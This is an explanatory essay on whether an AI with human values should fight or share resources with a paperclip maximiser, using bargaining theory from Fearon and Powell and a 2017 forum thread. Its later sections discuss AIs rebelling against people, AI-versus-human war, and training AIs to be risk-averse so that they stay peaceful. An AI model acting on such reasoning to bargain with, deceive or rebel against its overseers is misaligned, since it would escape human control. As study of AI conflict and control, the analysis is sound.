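# Whether an AI with human values should fight a paperclip maximiser or share resources with it

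## The question and the exchange it comes from

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In the usual story, which Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody asks a machine for one paperclip, and it makes a great many to be sure of producing one. In the popular version, it then turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips, followed by the rest of the universe. Paperclips are only an example, and *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for any superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) with a fixation on "some random goal".

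Suppose a paperclip maximiser exists alongside a second powerful AI, the human-values agent, which pursues what humans value. Both draw on the same matter and energy, so whatever one uses is lost to the other. The human-values agent can turn the maximiser off, but the maximiser will resist, and overcoming that resistance uses resources that could have gone to people. The question is whether the human-values agent should fight anyway or leave the maximiser running and let it have a share.

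Paperclips suit the question because the goal of maximising them doesn't overlap with human values at all. A state that conquers a province will usually still run schools there, and even the losers may see some good in that. But the human-values agent would consider a universe half full of paperclips half wasted, and the maximiser would see a flourishing city only as metal for making paperclips. Neither side gains anything from the other's success in itself, so any deal between them has to rest on self-interest alone.

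The question comes from the comment thread under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, where one commenter made much the same distinction. One reason to cooperate is that it is the best way to get what one wants, in which case the other agent is just another complex system to predict. The other reason is that one cares about the other agent's well-being for its own sake. The reply was that the discussion was mostly about self-interest, since it was hard to see why anyone would build an AI that cared about the well-being of "paperclippers". The commenter was not fully satisfied, arguing that much human cooperation rests on care even where it looks like calculation, and that it may take less computing to build an agent that cares than one that proves, case by case, that cooperation pays. That may well be true of agents in general, but it helps little with an agent that is stipulated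 to care only about paperclips.

A single-minded AI can still be intelligent. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that a paperclip maximiser would develop only the abilities that raise the number of paperclips, so it would not learn to write verses for their own sake. General intelligence might be one of those abilities, because it helps with tricking humans and building machinery. The rival in this problem can therefore plan, negotiate and lie.

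Three terms from decision theory recur throughout. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers; the maximiser's utility function is simply the count of paperclips. The *expected value* of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

An action with an even chance of yielding 100 or 40 has an expected value of 70. A *rational agent* takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it believes. An agent can meet this definition whether it values people or paperclips, and whether it chooses peace or war.

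### A post about self-modification

*Self-modification as a game theory problem* appeared on 26 June 2017 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. It describes a similarity between two technical problems, and does not mention war or paperclips. An AI that cooperates with a second AI has to make sure that the second AI's action will serve the first one's utility function. An AI that rewrites itself has to make sure of the same thing about its successor. According to the post, plain utility maximisation fails in both cases because no agent can fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. The post calls these situations "multiplayer", as opposed to "single player" ones, such as whether to eat a piece of chocolate, where the agent can work out what each choice leads to.

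The idea grew out of a toy model in a companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X faces one of two questions: would it like some chocolate, and does it accept some other program Y as its successor? X wins if it answers yes to chocolate and if every program in the line of successors that starts from it does too. The obvious safe policy is to accept Y only when there is a formal proof that Y is a winner. But a program with this policy cannot accept even an exact copy of itself, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem on what formal systems can prove. The post repairs the policy by weakening the test: X accepts Y if it can prove that Y will not go wrong in fewer steps than X would. (A step here is a link in the chain of successors.)

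An agent that has this much trouble vouching for its own copy seems likely to have much more trouble vouching for a stranger with an unknown goal. Commenters began discussing this problem almost immediately.

### War always, or war never

One commenter argued that creating an agent is different from meeting one. An agent knows the goal of any agent it builds, but it has no reason to believe the utility function announced by an agent it meets. Even source code sent as proof could be fake. The commenter expected that the more advanced the agents were, the harder it would be for either to prove its values to the other. Each would always suspect the other of cheating, and the safest course would be to destroy the other first. The commenter therefore concluded that "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", but admitted to having once put this too strongly. The only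 exception was two instances of the same source code, and even they might cheat.

When asked what "war" meant, the commenter explained that it meant trying to turn the other agent off. Another participant found this definition useless, since almost no human war has ended with the complete elimination of one side, and proposed "compete for resources" instead, which is broad enough to cover trade and even charity. The complaint is fair for most purposes, but the narrow definition is convenient for the paperclip problem because the option under consideration is turning the other agent off, and the losses to count are those incurred in doing so.

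The reply was equally sweeping in the opposite direction. On this account, war wastes resources and happens only because the two sides hold different beliefs about how it would go, at least one of which is false and harms the side that holds it. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome of a war and divide the resources in that proportion without fighting.

Suppose, for example, that the two agents have 100 units of resources between them, that a fight would destroy 20, and that the winner would take the remaining 80. If both believe that the human-values agent has a 75% chance of winning, it can expect 60 units from fighting and the maximiser can expect 20. If they instead divide the undamaged 100 units in the same proportion, the human-values agent gets 75 and the maximiser gets 25. They gain 15 and 5 units respectively over what they would expect from a fight, and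 these gains add up to the 20 units that the fight would have destroyed. The calculation is the same even though one agent will use its units for people and the other for paperclips.

Years later, someone discussing *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum restated that last point in terms of social science, saying that economic models of war do not generally predict war merely because the parties have different utility functions. A standard simple model already assumes that each person has entirely their own aims, and such people mostly trade. So the maximiser's strange goal is not by itself a reason to expect a fight.

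The word "never" is harder to defend. One commenter remarked that the argument fails if the disputed "resource" is the head of one of the agents on a plate, which cannot be divided. Matter and energy can be divided, so in this respect the paperclip case favours peace. A more serious objection came from a commenter who was reminded of the political scientist James Fearon. In a well-known 1995 paper, Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever fight a war that leaves both sides worse off than some bargain would. In the commenter's summary, he found pretty much only two mechanisms. The first is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate them. The second is the commitment problem, where a side cannot credibly promise to keep to the bargain later. The commenter thought superintelligent agents might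 escape the second, though this was not obvious, and saw less reason to dismiss the first.

The defender of peace answered such objections largely by raising the standard of rationality. A "sufficiently rational" agent was closer to a mathematical ideal than to any human being, and had to be able to precommit, or bind itself in advance to a later action. At another point, the same side argued that an idea of rationality that leads to predictably worse results is not rationality at all. Under these standards, the claim that sufficiently rational agents never fight is nearly true by definition, and the remaining question is whether any real agent would qualify. The claim that advanced agents always fight is also weak. Its supporters inferred that each side should attack because neither can be certain of the other, without considering what the attacker could lose. A suspicious agent may still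 prefer an uncertain peace to a ruinous war.

Later work gives a conditional answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's paper and concerns artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's). It argues that agents which maximise expected value can end up with a wasteful outcome only if at least one of a short list of conditions holds. One of these conditions is private information together with an incentive to keep it private. *Message to Any Future AI* is also conditional, but more hopeful. In it, Turchin suggests that several AIs could unite into one, with a joint utility function that reflects the resources each has put in, and that all of them would gain. But he adds that this works only if every one of them follows a cooperative decision theory (a rule for choosing that favours cooperation with others who use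 the same rule) and knows that the others do.

### From half the universe to a rule

The paperclip maximiser came up in the LessWrong thread when a commenter imagined two benevolent superintelligences, one of which feared that the other was a paperclip maximiser and began to fortify its power supply. The reply was that this would be a needless waste even if the other AI really were a maximiser, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would immediately merge into a single new AI with a combined utility function, as long as both used correct decision theory.

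The discussion then briefly went in circles. The first question was how one could be sure that a paperclip maximiser was rational in the required sense. The answer was that an irrational agent could cause all sorts of waste, but the claim was about sufficiently rational agents, and if the difficulty was proving one's rationality, a superintelligence would find a way. The response was that it could also find a way to fake the proof. A participant then dropped the general theory and asked what you would do if you could either turn the paperclipper off or cooperate with it by giving it half of the universe.

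The participant who favoured merging sketched a procedure two wary agents might follow. The next question was whether we should merge with a paperclipper at all if we could turn it off. The questioner compared merging to Britain's concessions to Hitler before the Second World War, which were made in the hope of preventing a war.

The two-sentence answer was that the AI should turn the paperclipper off if doing so would use no resources. But if a fight would use up X resources, "it's better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips".

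The maximiser would now get half of what the war would have destroyed, which is much less than the half of everything proposed in the question. In the earlier example, a fight destroys 20 of the 100 units. If the human-values agent is certain to win, as the answer seems to assume, fighting leaves it with 80 units. Giving away half the universe leaves it with 50, while giving away X/2, or 10 units, leaves it with 90. The maximiser also has a reason to accept, since it gets 10 units and would have none after a war. This partly answers the comparison with appeasement, because the agent concedes only when fighting would destroy resources, and in proportion to the amount destroyed. It doesn't address the other worry, that a rival may take the concession and come back for more.

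The answer included no reason for choosing half rather than a third or nine tenths. Any concession between zero and 20 units would leave both sides better off than fighting, and an even split of the saving is only the most obvious choice.

The questioner then tried to turn the answer into a rule, asking whether we should cooperate if Y, the amount it would take to turn the paperclipper off, is higher than X/2. A note at the end of the comment marks "higher" as a correction. X and Y can look like the same quantity, because a war in this thread is an attempt to turn the other agent off. The questioner raised a different doubt in the same comment, which was that a paperclipper that knew the rule would have a reason to make itself harder to turn off.

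To use this rule or a better one, a decision-maker has to know how much would be lost in a shutdown, how large a share the maximiser would settle for, and how much value each side gets from a given amount of resources. The decision-maker also has to know how likely each side is to win a fight, whether either could arm itself in the meantime, and whether both sides would keep an agreement.

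## Comparing the price of fighting with the share conceded

In the simplest case, the human-values agent is certain to succeed if it tries to turn the paperclip maximiser off, and all that matters is what the attempt would cost in resources. As before, Y is this price of shutdown. Let s be the conceded share, the amount the human-values agent lets go to paperclips under an agreement. Out of a stock of 100 units, fighting leaves it with 100 − Y and sharing leaves it with 100 − s, so sharing is better when

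$$100 - s > 100 - Y, \quad \text{or simply} \quad s < Y.$$

The comparison doesn't depend on how much the human-values agent owns. If it would lose 20 units by fighting, conceding 10 is better whether it owns 100 units or a billion.

How much the human-values agent dislikes paperclips makes no difference either, because metal destroyed in a war is as useless to people as metal made into paperclips. Giving resources to the maximiser may feel worse than losing them while defeating it, and that feeling would be justified if the maximiser could use them to prepare an attack. Otherwise, conceding 10 units is a smaller loss than having 20 destroyed in a war.

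The maximiser has no hope of winning a war, so it gains from any share above zero. Both sides would therefore rather settle on any share between zero and Y than fight.

### What "higher than X/2" could mean

The questioner in the 2017 exchange proposed cooperating if Y is greater than X/2. Whether that is good advice depends on what X stands for.

In the answer that prompted the rule, X was the amount that a war would destroy, which makes it the same quantity as Y. Any positive quantity is greater than half of itself, so under the rule the human-values agent should cooperate whenever shutdown would destroy anything at all. This is sound as long as the concession is X/2, because the agent then gives up only half of what it would lose by fighting. If a fight would destroy 2 of the agent's 100 units, for example, the agent keeps 99 by cooperating and 98 by fighting. But the rule is not much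 use as a threshold, because every positive loss meets it.

X might instead be the whole stock, which makes X/2 the half of the universe that the questioner originally offered the maximiser. The condition can then fail. If shutdown uses up 20 units, the agent should refuse to give away half. If it uses up 60, fighting leaves only 40 units, so giving away half and keeping 50 is the better choice. The questioner seems to have had this reading in mind, because the same comment warned that the maximiser would try to raise Y until it reached X/2. Y would have to start below X/2, which is impossible if X and Y are the same quantity.

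A failed test doesn't show that the agent should fight, since it can turn down a demand for half the stock and still offer a smaller share. The table shows how many units the human-values agent keeps at four different prices of fighting.

| Price of shutdown | Fight | Concede half the stock | Concede half the price of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
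| 90 | 10 | 50 | 55 |

Conceding half the stock becomes better than fighting once the price of fighting passes 50, as the rule implies. Yet the last column has the highest value in every row, including the rows where the agent would pass the test and could concede half the universe. The threshold can be used to judge one particular offer, but not whether another offer would be better. A refusal need not lead to war if either side can make a counter-offer.

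### When the fight could go either way

Certain victory is a convenient assumption, but a maximiser that can plan, negotiate and lie might also win. Let p be the probability that the human-values agent wins, and let d be the fraction of the stock that fighting destroys, whoever wins. The winner takes what is left and the loser gets nothing. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the war values, meaning what each side expects to end up with after a fight, are

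$$100\,p(1-d) = 100 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$$

for the human-values agent and

$$100\,(1-p)(1-d) = 100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 16$$

for the maximiser. The maximiser will accept no less than 16 units, and the human-values agent will accept no less than 64, so it can concede at most 36. Any paperclip share between 16 and 36 leaves both better off than they could expect to be after a fight. This is the bargaining range.

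The comparison of s with Y still works if Y stands for the expected loss from fighting. The human-values agent has a 20% chance of losing all 100 units, which adds 20 to Y, and an 80% chance of winning but losing the 20 units that the war destroys, which adds 16. Y is therefore 36, so the agent should be willing to concede at most 36 units.

The 2017 answer, a concession of X/2, does less well here. A maximiser with a one-in-five chance of winning would turn down those 10 units because it can expect 16 from fighting. Conceding half of what fighting would destroy is enough only when the maximiser has little or no hope of winning.

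Changing the odds moves the range up or down without making it wider or narrower. Its width is always the saving from peace, the resources that a fight would have destroyed:

$$\big[1 - p(1-d)\big] - (1-p)(1-d) = d.$$

With 20 units of destruction, the figures for four different chances of victory are as follows.

| Chance that the human-values agent wins | Its war value | The maximiser's war value | Paperclip shares that suit both |
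|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 to 36 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 20% | 16 | 64 | 64 to 84 |

Conceding half the universe looked far too generous when the human-values agent was certain to win, but it is a reasonable settlement between equals. Both sides would accept an even split if the human-values agent's chance of winning were between 37.5% and 62.5%. Below 37.5%, the maximiser would reject it.

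Dividing resources in proportion to strength also falls inside the range. This division came up in the 2017 thread, and the LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes it as well. When the human-values agent has an 80% chance of winning, the division gives 80 units to people and 20 to paperclips. But giving 30 units to paperclips would also suit both sides, and there is no reason so far to prefer either figure.

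### Fearon's bargaining range

The reasoning is a version of a result that Fearon (1995) proved for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon argues that to explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides did not find an agreement that both preferred to fighting. Historians often treat it as a sufficient explanation that the leaders on both sides thought war was a gamble worth taking despite the expected damage.

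Fearon directed this against a popular argument, formalised by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that war is rational when each side expects more from fighting than from staying at peace. The two agents might be so wary of each other that 40 of the 100 units lie unused in a no man's land, with 50 going to people and 10 to paperclips. War would then leave both better off, since they can expect 64 and 16 units from it, but dividing the whole stock into 80 and 20 would be better still for both. Comparing the present state of affairs only with war leaves out such a division, much as the X/2 rule leaves out every offer except one.

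In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, disagree about where to settle on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent the proportion of a territory that A controls. A's favourite outcome is 1 and B's is 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner imposes its favourite outcome. Fighting costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>, so A's expected value for war is p − c<sub>A</sub> and B's is 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer any settlement x to war if

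$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

As long as the costs are positive, this interval always contains something.

Fearon illustrates the point with two people who have to divide $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them, the $50 they can expect to win minus the $20 cost. Any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 is therefore better for both. The range of such splits is about $40 wide, which is the sum of their two $20 costs.

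In the paperclip example, fighting destroys part of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss. The human-values agent's expected loss is 80% of 20 units, or 16, and the maximiser's is 20% of 20 units, or 4. Putting these into Fearon's formula gives the human-values agent between 64 and 84 units, leaving the maximiser between 16 and 36.

The costs in the formula are relative to what each side hopes to gain. Fearon notes that two states with little to win from each other would have high values for c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> even if they expected little damage. A paperclip maximiser has a lot to win, because it could turn every unit the human-values agent holds into paperclips. Its cost value will therefore be low unless a fight would do a great deal of damage.

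Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, and both sides know there is only one, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, each side likes a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, what they are fighting over can be divided in any proportion. A maximiser that only counts paperclips meets the second assumption if twice the metal makes twice the paperclips, because it is then indifferent between a sure half and an even chance of the whole. Metal is easy to divide, which fits the third. In practice, the assumption about probability is the most likely to fail. If both people in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both.

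Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this model to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. In one example, each side has an even chance of winning and a war destroys 20% of the resources, so fighting is worth 0.4 of the total to each. Goldstein gives the bargaining range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but those are the values of war to the two sides. Both are 0.4 in his example, which would leave no range. The upper limit of A's share should be p(1 − d) + d, or 0.6. This correction supports his general point that peace can leave both sides better off.

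Goldstein places a more important limit on the model. A side that is vastly stronger than the other loses almost nothing by fighting, which he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. In the formula, p approaches 1 and d approaches 0, and the range shrinks towards a single point at which the weaker side gets nothing. A deal is worth making only to the extent that the maximiser can do damage or has some chance of winning.

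### However large the concession

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that in the standard model, the concession never becomes so large that an agent should fight instead. This holds even when the concession is 70 units out of 100, which is harder to accept than 16.

Powell's model is a game with a single offer. Suppose the maximiser currently holds 5 units and has a 20% chance of winning a war. It is dissatisfied, in Powell's sense, because it expects 16 units from fighting. The human-values agent proposes a new division, and the maximiser can accept it, reject it or go to war. If the maximiser rejects it without fighting, the human-values agent can attack or leave things as they are. A war ends when one side is eliminated, so it matches the narrow definition of war in the 2017 exchange.

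If both sides know all the relevant facts, the human-values agent knows that it must offer 16 units to prevent an attack. It then keeps 84, compared with the 64 it could expect from a war. Now suppose that the maximiser has a 90% chance of winning. Its war value is 72 units, so the human-values agent would have to give up 67 of the 95 it holds and would keep only 28. That is a dreadful bargain, but a war would leave it with 10% of 80 units, which is 8. It gains 20 units by paying in both cases. In general, the difference between what it keeps after buying the maximiser off and what it can expect from a fight is

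$$\big[1 - (1-p)(1-d)\big] - p(1-d) = d,$$

and neither the odds nor the present division makes any difference to it. The reason is that the smallest acceptable offer leaves the maximiser exactly as well off as a war would. Everything that peace saves must therefore go to the human-values agent. As Powell puts it, a satisfied state prefers appeasing its rival to fighting "no matter how large a concession it takes".

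The human-values agent should concede no more than the smallest share that would make the maximiser prefer peace, even if the maximiser demands more. The size of that share depends on the maximiser's prospects in a war. If they are poor, a demand for 50 units is a bluff or a mistake, and the human-values agent should refuse anything above 36. If they are good, the agent may lose less by conceding 50 units than by fighting.

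### Britain and Hitler

Powell thought this result exposed a weakness in theories that blame war on missing information, since those theories imply that well-informed states would always make concessions. He was not recommending appeasement. He used the same example that the questioner would raise in 2017.

After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British officials did not know how much Hitler wanted. Alexander Cadogan, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was prepared to believe that taking in Austria and the Sudeten Germans was only the first step in expanding east, but he did not think this was certain. Britain and France responded with larger and larger concessions. Powell describes this as a way of screening an opponent, by making a modest offer that an opponent with modest aims will accept and raising it if that fails. If missing information had been the whole problem, war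 would have come because Britain underestimated how much Hitler wanted.

According to Powell, better information made war between Britain and Germany more likely. When Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British learned more about him and became more certain that they could not satisfy him with any concessions they were willing to make. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

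One could reply that Germany was the side that lacked information, and that Hitler attacked Poland because he expected Britain to back down again. On 22 August 1939, Hitler told his commanders that the West would probably stay out. Three days later he ordered the invasion for the next morning, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He wanted time to see whether he could keep Britain out of the war. Powell concludes that Hitler would probably not have forced the Polish crisis that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm.

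But Powell thinks this affected when the war came, not whether it did. Hitler told his commanders in May 1939 that he doubted a peaceful settlement with England was possible in the long run, and that the armament programme for a showdown would be complete by 1943 or 1944. In the summer of 1940, with France defeated and Britain still refusing to negotiate, he launched an air offensive and prepared an invasion. By then, he could hardly have doubted Britain's resolve. Powell admits that no one can observe what two fully informed governments would have done, but the evidence from 1940 makes his judgement plausible.

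So by this arithmetic, Britain should have made a deal, but it refused even though it had a fairly accurate picture of its opponent. Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible example of a leader who liked to gamble, which might explain some of this. Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, and lists Czechoslovakia among the cases in which the thing conceded is itself a source of military strength. A state that gives up such territory is weaker when the next demand arrives. The single-offer game leaves this out because it ends after one offer.

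The questioner's 2017 objection therefore has some force, but it applies to repeated demands, not to conceding resources to a dangerous rival as such. When s is compared with Y, it should be the total that the human-values agent will end up conceding. In the example where the expected loss from fighting is 36 units, conceding 16 units once is clearly better than fighting. If the maximiser comes back twice and gets 16 units each time, the human-values agent has conceded 48 units and would have done better to fight at the beginning.

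The comparison with Hitler is misleading in another respect. Cadogan and his colleagues were trying to find out whether Hitler's appetite had a limit, and a great deal depended on the answer. A paperclip maximiser will by definition always want more metal, but this does not determine how much it will accept to avoid a war. If it has a 20% chance of winning, it can expect 16 units from a war and will prefer a reliable 20. An opponent with unlimited wants can therefore settle for a small share if its prospects in a war are poor and stay that way. The human-values agent should worry less about how much the maximiser wants than about whether the concession would improve the maximiser's chances in a later fight.

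### Whether two maximisers can "agree to disagree"

A broader objection is that agents that want the whole universe can't make peace on any terms. A paperclip maximiser wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and a pencil maximiser wants to fill it with pencils. Only one can succeed, so each must eventually destroy the other. The same would apply to maximisers of metal and plastic paperclips. If this were right, the human-values agent would have no reason to work out what to offer, because it too wants to use the whole universe.

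Two sides can both prefer a settlement to war even when, as here, no outcome could be ideal for both. Fearon finds such settlements for two states that want opposite ends of the line. It doesn't follow from each side wanting everything that each will fight for everything, as the objection assumes, because fighting brings only a chance of getting it. A maximiser that counts paperclips would rather have 100 units, but if 100 is not on offer, it will take 20 for certain over a gamble worth 16 on average.

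Scott Alexander describes a similar case, quoted on the LessWrong page *Values handshakes*. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. Alexander gives several reasons that make war less attractive even to agents that care only about their own product. Either could lose and disappear. Both would have to put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The loser might resort to scorched-earth tactics. The winner might emerge so weak that a third party could destroy it, a risk that a model with only two sides leaves out.

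The phrase "agree to disagree" also has a technical meaning, which counts against the objection. Fearon cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) that two agents can't have common knowledge both that they are rational and that they differ on how likely some event is. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two rational maximisers therefore couldn't openly go on disagreeing about who would win a war, though they could still want different things. They need a shared estimate of the odds to see which divisions would suit them both.

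Some goals would rule out a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies two kinds of agent for which war might involve no loss by their own standards. A purely spiteful agent acts as if it aims to make the other agent's outcome as bad as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything except its preferred settlement. The center considers both extremes unlikely and places them at the far end of a spectrum of preferences that shrink the bargaining range.

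The running example shows how spite has this effect. Suppose that the maximiser gains one point for each unit that goes to paperclips and loses k points for each unit that goes to people. With war values of 64 and 16, it will accept a share s only if

$$s - k(100 - s) \ge 16 - 64k, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \ge \frac{16 + 36k}{1 + k}.$$

An ordinary paperclip maximiser has k = 0 and will settle for 16 units. If it dislikes a unit going to people as much as it likes a unit going to paperclips, k is 1 and its minimum rises to 26, which halves the range of possible deals. With k = 4, the minimum is 32. The human-values agent's limit stays at 36, so a deal remains possible unless the maximiser cares only about doing harm.

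A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people, which makes it an easier opponent than a spiteful one. A real AI with a strange goal might not be so indifferent. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that rewarding an AI in training for doing better than its opponents, instead of for doing well, gives it a reason to accept worse results for itself to damage theirs. A maximiser trained this way might be harder to buy off.

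## Converting resources into what each side values

The calculations so far treat every unit of resources as worth the same, no matter how many units its owner already has. That suits a paperclip maximiser, but it may not suit an AI with human values. The first 10 units might feed and house everybody alive, while the last 10 might only add a few more holiday resorts. The AI with human values could then give up half its resources and keep far more than half of what it cares about.

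Value is *linear* in resources if each extra unit adds the same amount, and *diminishing* if each adds less than the one before. It is *satiable* if it cannot rise above some ceiling, however many resources are added. An agent with diminishing value is *risk-averse*. It prefers a sure amount of resources to a gamble with the same average, because the units it might lose matter more to it than the units it might win. An agent with linear value is *risk-neutral* and cares only about the average.

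In the war from the previous section, the human-values agent has an 80% chance of ending up with 80 units and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing. If its value is linear, this gamble is worth 64 units to it, and it will concede at most 36. Suppose instead that it values resources by their square root, so that 25 units are worth 5 points and 100 units only 10. The war is then worth

$$0.8\sqrt{80} + 0.2\sqrt{0} \approx 7.16 \text{ points.}$$

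A sure holding of about 51 units has the same value, since 7.16 squared is about 51. The agent will therefore concede up to 49 units to avoid the same war.

The table gives the limits for both sides. In the last row, value rises steadily up to 40 units and then stops.

| How the side values resources | Most the human-values agent would concede | Least the maximiser would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36 | 16 |
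| Square root | 49 | 3 |
| Satiable at 40 units | 68 | 8 |

If the human-values agent values resources by their square root and the maximiser values them linearly, both prefer any paperclip share between 16 and 49 units to war. This range is about 33 units wide, although war would destroy only 20. The other 13 arise because the human-values agent is risk-averse and would accept less to avoid the gamble of war. Fearon notes that if both sides are risk-averse, some agreements would be better for both than war even if war destroyed nothing.

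Risk aversion makes no difference when the human-values agent is certain to win. It then chooses between fighting, which leaves it 80 units, and conceding s units, which leaves it 100 − s. If it always prefers more to less, it will concede up to 20. A satiable agent is an exception. If it can use only 40 units, it has enough whether it fights and keeps 80 or concedes as many as 60.

### Whether human values are linear

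Much of what people want for themselves has quickly diminishing returns, since a second house adds less to a life than the first. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the returns on altruistic wants diminish more slowly and may even be linear. As people get richer, they should therefore spend more on the wants whose returns diminish slowest. An agent dividing up the universe is extremely rich, so these wants would determine most of its choices.

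Today's billionaires provide weak evidence against the idea that wealth makes people altruistic. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion of that. But selfish wants can also be linear in resources. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Human values could be close to linear on a cosmic scale whether or not people become more generous.

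The main argument against linear value is that it leads to fanatical choices. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares a gamble, with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 99.999% chance of extinction, to a guaranteed future that is good by ordinary standards but confined to our solar system. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the gamble yields 200,000 galaxies in expectation, and a linear view strongly favours it. A human-values agent with this view would go to war against a vastly stronger maximiser even if it offered to leave the solar system alone. Few people would want an agent to take that risk on their behalf.

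A ceiling on value would avoid this, but the essay argues that most ceilings cause other problems. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a great many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A small stretch of a curve is almost straight, so value is again linear in practice. If the ceiling instead applies only to the difference that humanity makes, one has to decide how to combine good and bad things.

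One option is to give good and bad things separate curves and add the results. If a good solar system takes humanity more than halfway to the upper limit on value, and bad things count equally, then a solar system's worth of suffering cancels more than half of the most value any civilisation could achieve, even one that fills every reachable galaxy. The other option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve. But then adding a single good solar system to a universe where a million good galaxies cancel out a million bad ones would make that universe mostly great. Forethought finds this strange and concludes that views satisfied by a modest future are unlikely to be right.

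If separate curves are correct, the human-values agent should consider both the size of the maximiser's share and what the maximiser would do with it. Making paperclips would only waste metal, but if the maximiser ran its factories with minds that could suffer, conceding even a small share might do more harm than a war.

It is still unclear what human values are, but an agent can act sensibly without knowing. Forethought points out that satisfying a satiable view takes very few resources on a cosmic scale. The human-values agent could therefore give up a lot to secure a first solar system or galaxy, and bargain over the rest as if value were linear in resources.

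### Whether a paperclip maximiser is linear

Even a maximiser that simply counts paperclips would value each extra unit of resources less than the last if it mined the easiest ore first, because later units would yield fewer paperclips. Wanting "as many paperclips as possible" also doesn't determine how much risk a maximiser would take. It means preferring 100 paperclips to 50, but not necessarily preferring an even chance of 100 or none to a certain 40. An agent that values the square root of the number of paperclips would also want as many as possible, but it would choose the certain 40.

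In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the proposal is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else they want. A risk-neutral paperclip AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it to stay peaceful. The recommended alternative values wealth of w dollars at, for example,

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Suppose that such an AI sees a 50% chance of succeeding in a rebellion and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It will stay peaceful for about $394. With the maximiser's 20% chance of winning and full trust in the promise, the same formula gives about $22. But if the AI thought a successful rebellion more likely than payment, no sum would be enough, because even infinite wealth is worth only 1.

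Forethought argues that a clever AI need not abandon a preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, even if it seems absurd. The preference satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, Forethought says, so nobody could exploit it through a series of losing trades. Training is a more practical difficulty, since developers can only offer an AI small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether the resulting caution extends to enormous stakes, using the language model Qwen3-8B. Forethought describes early results as showing substantial but imperfect generalisation.

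A human-values agent did not train the maximiser it meets, so it does better to assume that the maximiser is linear. An offer of slightly more than 16 units will satisfy either a linear or a risk-averse maximiser, while an offer of 4 will satisfy only a risk-averse one.

### Paying in what the other side wants most

The two sides may also value the same resources differently. Suppose that half of the 100 units are habitable planets and half are metal asteroids. A unit of planets is worth 1.5 points to the human-values agent, and a unit of asteroids is worth 0.5. For the maximiser, which finds asteroids easier to mine, the values are reversed. The whole stock is worth 100 points to either side. If war destroys both kinds equally, war is still worth 64 points to one side and 16 to the other.

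If the maximiser gets 20% of each kind of resource, it has 20 points and the human-values agent has 80. If it takes the same 20 units entirely in asteroids, it has 30 points and the human-values agent has 90. It could also take all 50 units of asteroids, leaving each side with 75 points. If all units were alike, a linear human-values agent would do worse by giving up half the stock than by going to war, but here it does 11 points better.

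Forethought gives a larger example, in which one group wants a pleasant civilisation of ordinary size and another wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The first takes the Milky Way, the second takes every other reachable galaxy, and each gets nearly everything it wants. The same split could work with a paperclip maximiser in place of the second group. The sides can also trade if one is in more of a hurry or minds risk less than the other. For instance, the side that minds risk less could take distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

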